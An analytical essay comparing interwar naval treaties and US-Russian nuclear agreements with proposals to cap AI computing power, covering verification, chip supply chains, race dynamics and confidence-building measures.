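Many officials value predictability more than reductions. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2010 that without New START the United States would have neither limits on Russia's forces nor insight into them. He was worried about planning. Suppose a rival has 500 missiles, and analysts think it could have between 400 and 800 in five years. A cautious government will prepare for 800. If a verified cap holds the rival to 500, the government can prepare for 500, even though the treaty has not removed any missiles.

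In the late 1950s American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes. Better information can prevent some of an arms race without a cap, but it cannot commit either side to future limits, as a cap does.

Some agreements between the wars provided only information. Greece and Turkey in 1930, and Turkey and the Soviet Union in 1931, could not work out a ratio because their ships and coasts were too different. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, they instead promised each other six months' notice before ordering or laying down a new warship. The British Admiralty supported the 1935 naval agreement with Germany partly because it also wanted reliable facts about German construction.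 Some of the information it received was false, including information about *Bismarck*, so such agreements make construction predictable only to the extent that reports can be checked.

Since New START expired, the United States and Russia have each been less sure what weapons the other has. Lewis and Stein point out that keeping to the old numbers informally would preserve the treaty's central limits but none of its definitions or verification. Without agreed definitions, each side can decide for itself what counts as a deployed strategic weapon. Lewis cites Oreshnik, a new Russian missile that Putin can describe as intercontinental or intermediate-range, as suits him.

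### Success within limits, or a costly illusion

In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) distinguishes arms control that only sets technical limits on weapons from arms control that also settles political conflicts. She argues that the broader approach can help rearrange relations between powers as well as regulate their forces.

Besides limiting navies, the Washington conference produced a treaty in which the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect each other's Pacific possessions, and another on trade with China and China's territorial integrity. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* says the naval limits came about because the United States, Britain and Japan had temporarily resolved their political differences. When Japan later set out to conquer much of China, the naval conferences offered no comparable settlement.

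Some of the best evidence in the treaties' favor comes from Anglo-American relations. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) concludes that the treaties failed to end naval rivalry but let Britain give up its supremacy to the United States with very little friction. British leaders could tell the public that they were conceding parity. A rising power overtook the world's strongest navy without a war or a lasting quarrel, an outcome that could not be safely assumed in 1920. Still, the two countries had already avoided war for a century, so they might have managed this without the treaties.

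Sceptics think that the restraint credited to the treaties had other causes, and they blame the treaties for some of the weakness that followed. *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (Kaufman, 1990) re-examines the theory behind American naval limitation in light of the conferences of 1921–22, 1930 and 1935–36. Costlow draws five lessons from the Washington conference, including that competition moves to uncapped weapons. He argues that arms control mostly records decisions that governments have already made. Britain had adopted the Ten Year Rule in 1919, under which the armed forces were to assume no great war for ten years, and Congress was already cutting the American navy. He also argues that the capacity to build weapons matters as much as the weapons themselves, citing Britain and Japan, which came to Washington because they expected to lose an arms race.

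Limits do not make enemies friendly. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan began to treat war with the United States as inevitable in its defence policy just when the treaty had left neither navy able to attack the other. Supporters can reply that a limit is most useful in this situation, because two governments that expect to fight are better off if they cannot.

Costlow's most serious charge is that the treaties weakened deterrence in the 1930s. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next treaty might require it to scrap, and the British Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers while politicians hoped for further reductions. Britain and the United States therefore rearmed late, which gave Japan a reason to strike before they caught up.

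Hoffman and Stimson answer part of this well by pointing out that the treaties permitted many ships that Congress refused to buy. Costlow's first and last lessons are also hard to reconcile. If arms control only reflects what governments have already decided, it can hardly have done much to weaken them. He could reply that a public mood may produce a treaty, which then prolongs the mood. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, though more favourable to the treaties, supports him on this point. By 1935 the American public was so attached to naval reduction that the Roosevelt administration could not credibly threaten Japan with a building race if Japan left the treaty system.

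The treaties look like a success from 1922 to about 1931 and of doubtful value afterwards. They saved the parties money on battleships and gave the three governments an acceptable reason to stop building them. They did not keep the peace after Japan's aims changed. According to the study for the agency, supporters expected too much of these agreements, while opponents denied that they could do any good. Both groups judged a limit on warships by whether it prevented a world war, which no limit on one kind of weapon could do.

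### Whether the conditions of the 1920s could return

Maurer and Maurer accept that the Washington treaty was a breakthrough but doubt that anyone could repeat it today. Writing in 2023 about nuclear talks with China and Russia, they argue that elected politicians, newspapers and voters in the three leading naval powers pressed for naval cuts in 1921. China has no free press to question its nuclear build-up, and its leaders want to catch up before negotiating. Maurer and Maurer therefore recommend that the United States modernise its forces first, to give its rivals a reason to negotiate.

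The evidence about public opinion holds for the naval treaties but not for the nuclear ones. The Soviet Union had no free press in 1972 and still agreed to SALT I. By the late 1980s, economic strain had given its leaders a reason, independent of voters, to cut their nuclear arsenal. A Chinese government could likewise decide that it has better uses for its money, although there is little sign of this yet.

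The advice to build first is also risky. It worked in 1921, but by Maurer and Maurer's own account it failed at the end of the 1930s, when Japan's leaders chose to attack before the new American fleet was ready. A build-up can persuade a rival to negotiate if the rival thinks it can live with the likely terms. Otherwise, it gives the rival a reason to attack before the build-up is finished.

### When caps have held

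Four conditions recur in the periods when governments agreed on caps and kept them. The parties wanted to save money, each could tolerate the balance of forces the cap produced, their worst political disputes were settled or at least quiet, and each could observe the unit the treaty limited. The table applies these conditions to six episodes, including three in which the parties failed to agree on a cap or let one end. The entries are judgements, and a historian could dispute several.

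| Episode | Wish to save money | Tolerable balance | Political disputes | Observable unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Strong | Yes, for the governments | Mostly settled | Yes | Cap agreed |
| Geneva, 1927 | Strong | Not in cruisers | Minor | Yes | No agreement |
| Japan's exit, 1934–36 | Weak in Japan | Not for Japan | Serious, over China | Yes | Cap ended |
| SALT I, 1972 | Moderate | Yes | Eased | Yes | Cap agreed |
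| START I, 1991 | Strong in Moscow | Yes | Mostly settled | Yes, with inspections | Cap agreed |
| New START, 2026 | Weak | In doubt because of China | Serious, over Ukraine | Only partly, without inspections | Cap expired |

Limits may need a unit that can be observed, but that clearly isn't enough, since the naval powers could still count battleships when their treaty ended. Other cases support the idea that governments accept limits to save money. The study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found this motive behind the British-American agreement of 1817 to limit warships on the Great Lakes and the naval pact between Argentina and Chile in 1902. The governments in those two cases also had broadly defensive strategies. The study concludes that naval limits broke down when one party put imperial ambition ahead of saving money, as Japan did in the 1930s.

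Settling disputes seems to matter more for agreeing on a cap than for keeping to it. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the SALT II limits for more than six years after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States and Russia met New START's limits on time in 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea. Governments that distrust each other can evidently keep to a limit that requires little sacrifice, although they may find it very hard to negotiate a new one.

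The condition that best fits the six episodes is a balance that governments could tolerate. Geneva is especially informative because the United States and Britain were at peace, wanted to save money and could count each other's cruisers, but could not agree on how many each should have. This explanation is partly circular, though, because the usual evidence for whether a government could tolerate a balance is whether it signed the treaty and stayed in it.

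Six episodes are also too few to show which conditions are necessary. Four conditions, each present or absent, give 16 possible combinations, most of which have never occurred. The episodes are not independent either, because the American and Soviet negotiators of 1991 were building on the agreements of 1972. Anyone who draws up such a list already knows how each case ended and can choose the conditions to fit. The agency's 1968 study warned that the interwar agreements could supply a precedent for almost any sophisticated argument. It is sensible to ask whether a proposed cap meets the four conditions, but the answers cannot be used to calculate the odds that it would last.

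## Where AI differs from warships and missiles

The naval and nuclear treaties limited weapons that governments ordered, paid for and usually kept for decades. Companies build most AI and replace their best models within months, and a thief can copy a model without taking the original. A lead in AI might also last longer than any lead in battleships or warheads did. Each difference weakens some of the treaties' lessons for AI but not others.

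### Private owners and civilian uses

In 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, the political scientist Robert Farley writes that the Washington treaty benefited greatly because battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide". Battleships also had only a military purpose and were bought only by governments, so banks and hospitals lost no services when governments stopped ordering them. AI, by contrast, is a general-purpose technology that Lamberth and Scharre compare to electricity, and companies own most of what a cap would limit.

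Shipbuilders had a stake in naval limits, as AI companies do in limits on AI. Three American shipbuilders sent a lobbyist, William Shearer, to the 1927 Geneva conference, where he worked against an agreement. But shipbuilders could sell battleships only to governments, so a treaty that stopped the orders also stopped the building. An AI company has millions of customers besides governments and will keep building unless its own government forbids it.

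To honour an AI cap, a government therefore has to pass laws that bind its companies, whereas the naval powers could mostly comply by restraining themselves. Some treaties already apply to private firms this way. Under Article XV of the 1922 treaty, warships that yards in the five member countries built for other countries had to stay within the limits on the members' own ships. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, obliges members to pass national laws and lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. In the AI agreement Daley imagines, national law would bind laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters.

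The American government can act quickly against an AI company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. The article also mentions reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. Depending on a company in this way gives the government less reason to cap it, even though it has the legal power to do so.

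An agreement meant to stop any single actor from dominating would need limits on companies as well as countries. If a treaty allowed a country 60 units of computing capacity, one company could own 55 of them without breaking the treaty. If no company could own more than 15, the country would need at least four companies to use its full allowance. A limit on companies alone would not work either, because in a crisis a government could take over ten companies with 15 units each and control 150.

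The drafters would also have to decide what counts as a company's capacity. OpenAI has rented much of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, so a limit on ownership would restrict those two companies but not OpenAI. A limit on use would restrict OpenAI but let Microsoft build unlimited capacity for other customers.

Civilian use makes cheating harder to recognise. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when neither the armed forces nor the economy depends much on it. AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty covering all of it to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds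 people at nearly all mental tasks, because such a project would need the largest data centres and no economy depends on superintelligence yet.

The distinction is less clear than they suggest, because companies already train commercial models in the largest data centres. An inspector could not tell from the size of a training run whether it would produce a commercial product or a superintelligence, so the parties would have to ban every run above a certain size, including profitable ones. The test also counts against a permanent limit on shares of AI power, which would apply to AI in general whether or not anyone was close to superintelligence.

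### Months instead of decades

A battleship took three to four years to build, and under the 1922 treaty a navy generally kept it for 20. Data centres go up much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI took 122 days, by its own account, to get 100,000 chips running in an empty factory in Memphis. Building on a new site takes longer. Construction of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and the first two of eight planned buildings were running by September 2025. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every year or two, and the big data centre companies expect a server to last about six years at most.

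Models change even faster. In 2025 Anthropic released new versions of its largest model in May, August and November. In April 2026 it withheld a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, from general release, and by June it had brought out Claude Fable 5.

AI models change so quickly that long negotiations would be as much of a problem as the naval treaties' long notice periods and infrequent reviews. SALT II took six and a half years to negotiate, and a company that releases a new leading model every three months would release 26 in that time. If negotiators began with limits on particular models, those models would be out of use by the time they reached an agreement.

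Negotiations can be quick, though. The naval powers needed only twelve weeks in Washington, partly because Hughes began with a complete proposal. Some parts of AI also change about as slowly as a navy. TSMC broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about as long as it took to build a battleship. A country that wants many more chips than existing factories can supply has to wait years for new factories.

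A cap on the total stock of chips could therefore operate on a slower timetable than a cap on models. Finke's four months' notice, which matches the fastest construction time for a data centre, would be ample warning of a new chip factory. But the slower timetable would not help against an owner who switched existing chips to forbidden training.

### Models that a thief can copy

A trained model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A connection that carries ten billion bits a second could move it in about 13 minutes.

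Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep its model safe from a capable state. Cutting the computers off from outside networks and watching the staff closely would help, but these measures might drive good researchers away. Moving the whole project to one secure site would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. Even the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.

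Copying also makes reductions harder to verify. Under START I, the United States cut up surplus B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph. A laboratory could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, it cannot take them back.

A limit on chips avoids most of this problem because a stolen model needs chips to run on. Suppose the leading country has 75 units of computing capacity and its rival has 15. If the rival steals the leader's best model, the two have equally good AI, but the leader can still run five copies for every one of the rival's. Similarly, stolen bomb designs saved Soviet scientists time, but the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and produce plutonium before its first test in 1949.

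Being able to copy AI models could even help negotiators. Hughes could not have given Japan a battleship without paying for a new one or losing an American one. A country that leads in AI could give its rival access to its best model and still keep it. That would cost little money, but the leader would no longer be the only country with the model, which may be the advantage it most wants to keep.

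### Whether a lead could become permanent

By the 1970s neither superpower could attack the other without risking its own destruction, because enough of the other side's missiles would survive, especially those on submarines, to strike back. A few hundred extra warheads did not change this, so each side could accept a limit without fearing that a small disadvantage would be fatal. The ABM Treaty helped preserve the balance by prohibiting either side from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles.

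Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on the parties accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might offer no such basis for restraint. A country that expected to lose might welcome limits, or even just advance warning of its rival's training runs, but one that expected to win a lasting monopoly would not.

Nobody knows whether AI could give a country a permanent advantage. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities more widely. An agreement would be hard to reach if the leading country believed its advantage could become permanent, even if it was wrong.

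Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state, including one with nuclear weapons, and that the major governments know this. They argue that this belief, which drives the race, should discourage it, because a rival that expected to lose would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project finished. The rival might use cyber or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited.

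The leader would avoid this danger in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing, so the leader would have no reason to race either. The leader might hide the project, but the buildings, power supply and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

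Winning an AI race could also be disastrous. The winner's advantage would be decisive only if AI improved suddenly, because other countries would otherwise catch up. A sudden improvement would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. Many Americans who support a race want to protect democracy from China, but Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could also destroy democracy.

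They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to abstain if it expects the other to abstain, and to race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever it expected the other to do. Their example gives each country 10 points if both abstain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit the argument in the text.) If the rival abstains with probability p, a country expects 10p points from abstaining and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should abstain if p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so on these numbers fairly weak inspections would be enough.

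The result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone, and Daley's leader would disagree about that payoff. The table keeps the other payoffs the same.

| Points for racing alone | How likely the rival must be to abstain before a country should |
|---|---|
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman's example) | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 10 or more | Abstaining is never the better choice |

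A leader that expected to control its superintelligence and use it safely might well put the value of racing alone above 10. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections would not remove the leader's reason to race. Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only for a government that takes the dangers of winning seriously.

In another of their examples, the United States can rely much less on trust. It is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead. Stopping would be the better choice only if good inspections brought the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 per cent. The example leaves out war. If the United States also saw a 15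 per cent chance that China would attack to stop the project, its total risk from going ahead would rise to about 24 per cent, more than the 20 per cent risk from stopping, and it should stop.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which lagging countries regularly entered direct military conflict. Real governments have been more cautious with nuclear rivals. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. The Soviet Union hinted at an attack on China in 1969 but did not carry one out. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to use in return. The United States has thousands, so China seems more likely to try sabotage or theft than an air raid.

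Katzke and Futerman expect that if AI improves gradually, other countries will keep up well enough that no lead becomes decisive. The leader would then give up less by accepting a cap, and the bargain would look more like the nuclear treaties. Daley is right that those treaties offer no model for a race that one side expects to win for good, but that objection is strongest when winning would also be most dangerous.

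### Large sites and few suppliers

AI still shares some of the features that made battleships easy to count. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling included. A data centre with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. The full Abilene campus is to have about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but the images don't show what the chips are doing.

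The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, as it was for a battleship's heavy guns and armour. But each naval power had its own armour works, whereas the United States and China would need help from the Netherlands (home of ASML), Taiwan (home of TSMC) and probably South Korea to enforce a cap. Countries outside the agreement would be constrained too, because they couldn't easily build a rival stock of chips without the same suppliers. That constraint would weaken if Chinese firms learned to make comparable machines and chips.

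Few countries would have to agree to a cap on AI power. Lamberth and Scharre argue that Cold War arms control was easier because only two superpowers had to agree. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Those two governments could therefore cap most existing compute, provided their companies did not move it elsewhere.

### Confidence-building measures

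Some people who doubt that governments can agree on a cap draw more modest proposals from the same history. Lonergan (2026) calls arms control for AI problematic in the War on the Rocks article *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* and recommends confidence-building measures, which are meant to keep rivals from accidentally starting a war that neither wants. Lonergan mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran in spring 2026. A cap on computing capacity would not have prevented the mistake, but a quick call between the two governments might have corrected it.

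The best precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add permanent centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Lonergan concedes that voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Even then, a country that stops doing what others expect gives them early warning.

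The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel and a dialogue, which would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power and have no verification or enforcement. Other proposals would go further and limit how governments use AI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, and wants both countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

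Even agreeing on red lines may be too ambitious for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against using the US-China dialogue to negotiate limits on AI models. The former American official Chris McGuire would use it that way, seeking modest constraints on both countries. The paper also says the next round could not deliver the red lines that the analyst Paul Triolo proposes on cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft.

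### Anticipatory arms control

Anticipatory arms control aims to set rules for a dangerous technology before companies and armed forces depend on it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, describes an effort to do this for AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. More than 100 experts from governments, universities and companies met at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. The organisers do not want to replace existing treaties, but they think that diplomacy by consensus is too slow and that a lack of verification weakens the Biological Weapons Convention.

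*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles. Under these principles, AI must not start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and both civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any system that advises on it. Developers should check for nuclear and biological dangers before releasing a model and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Efforts to restrict dangerous capabilities should come with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting them. The principles do not limit the size of training runs or the computing capacity a country or company may own.

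States rarely control a technology this early. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) argues that governments keep new technologies secret to stop others from copying them, but that this also hides who is ahead. By the time the leader learns that others are following, it is usually too late for a preventive limit. AI companies advertise their models and publish test results, so governments can judge each other's progress better than they could with a secret weapon. That helps less when a company keeps its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

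Early rules can also restrict the wrong thing. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany used canisters for its first large gas attack, at Ypres in 1915, so the attack was technically legal, as Lamberth and Scharre recount. The later ban on blinding lasers has worked better because it prohibits weapons designed to blind people, whatever their power or mechanism. A rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons would likewise still apply if developers replaced today's AI models with something quite different.

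The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, a partner in the second Asilomar conference due in April 2027, is writing voluntary guidelines for companies whose AI has military uses, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. Sofi (2026) complains in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that AI companies are not bound by existing arms control agreements, and voluntary guidelines would not change that.

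| Measure | What it would limit | What it would not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline and incident reports | The risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | What either side builds or how it uses AI |
| Red lines proposed by Sisson and Jiang | AI decisions to use nuclear weapons; autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems | Computing capacity, training and most military uses |
| Asilomar principles | AI's role in nuclear decisions; the release of models without safety checks | The size of training runs; any country's or company's share |
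| UN guidelines for companies | The conduct of firms that choose to follow them | Firms that refuse; the amount of AI anyone owns |

These measures are a good place to start if the main worry is accidental war, and governments could adopt them without agreeing on how much AI anyone may have. They would do little to stop one country or company from dominating the rest. They could make a cap easier to negotiate later, since Lamberth and Scharre note that arms control agreements often build on earlier ones. The superpowers signed their first limits on strategic arms nine years after they set up the hotline. Lonergan warns, however, that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.
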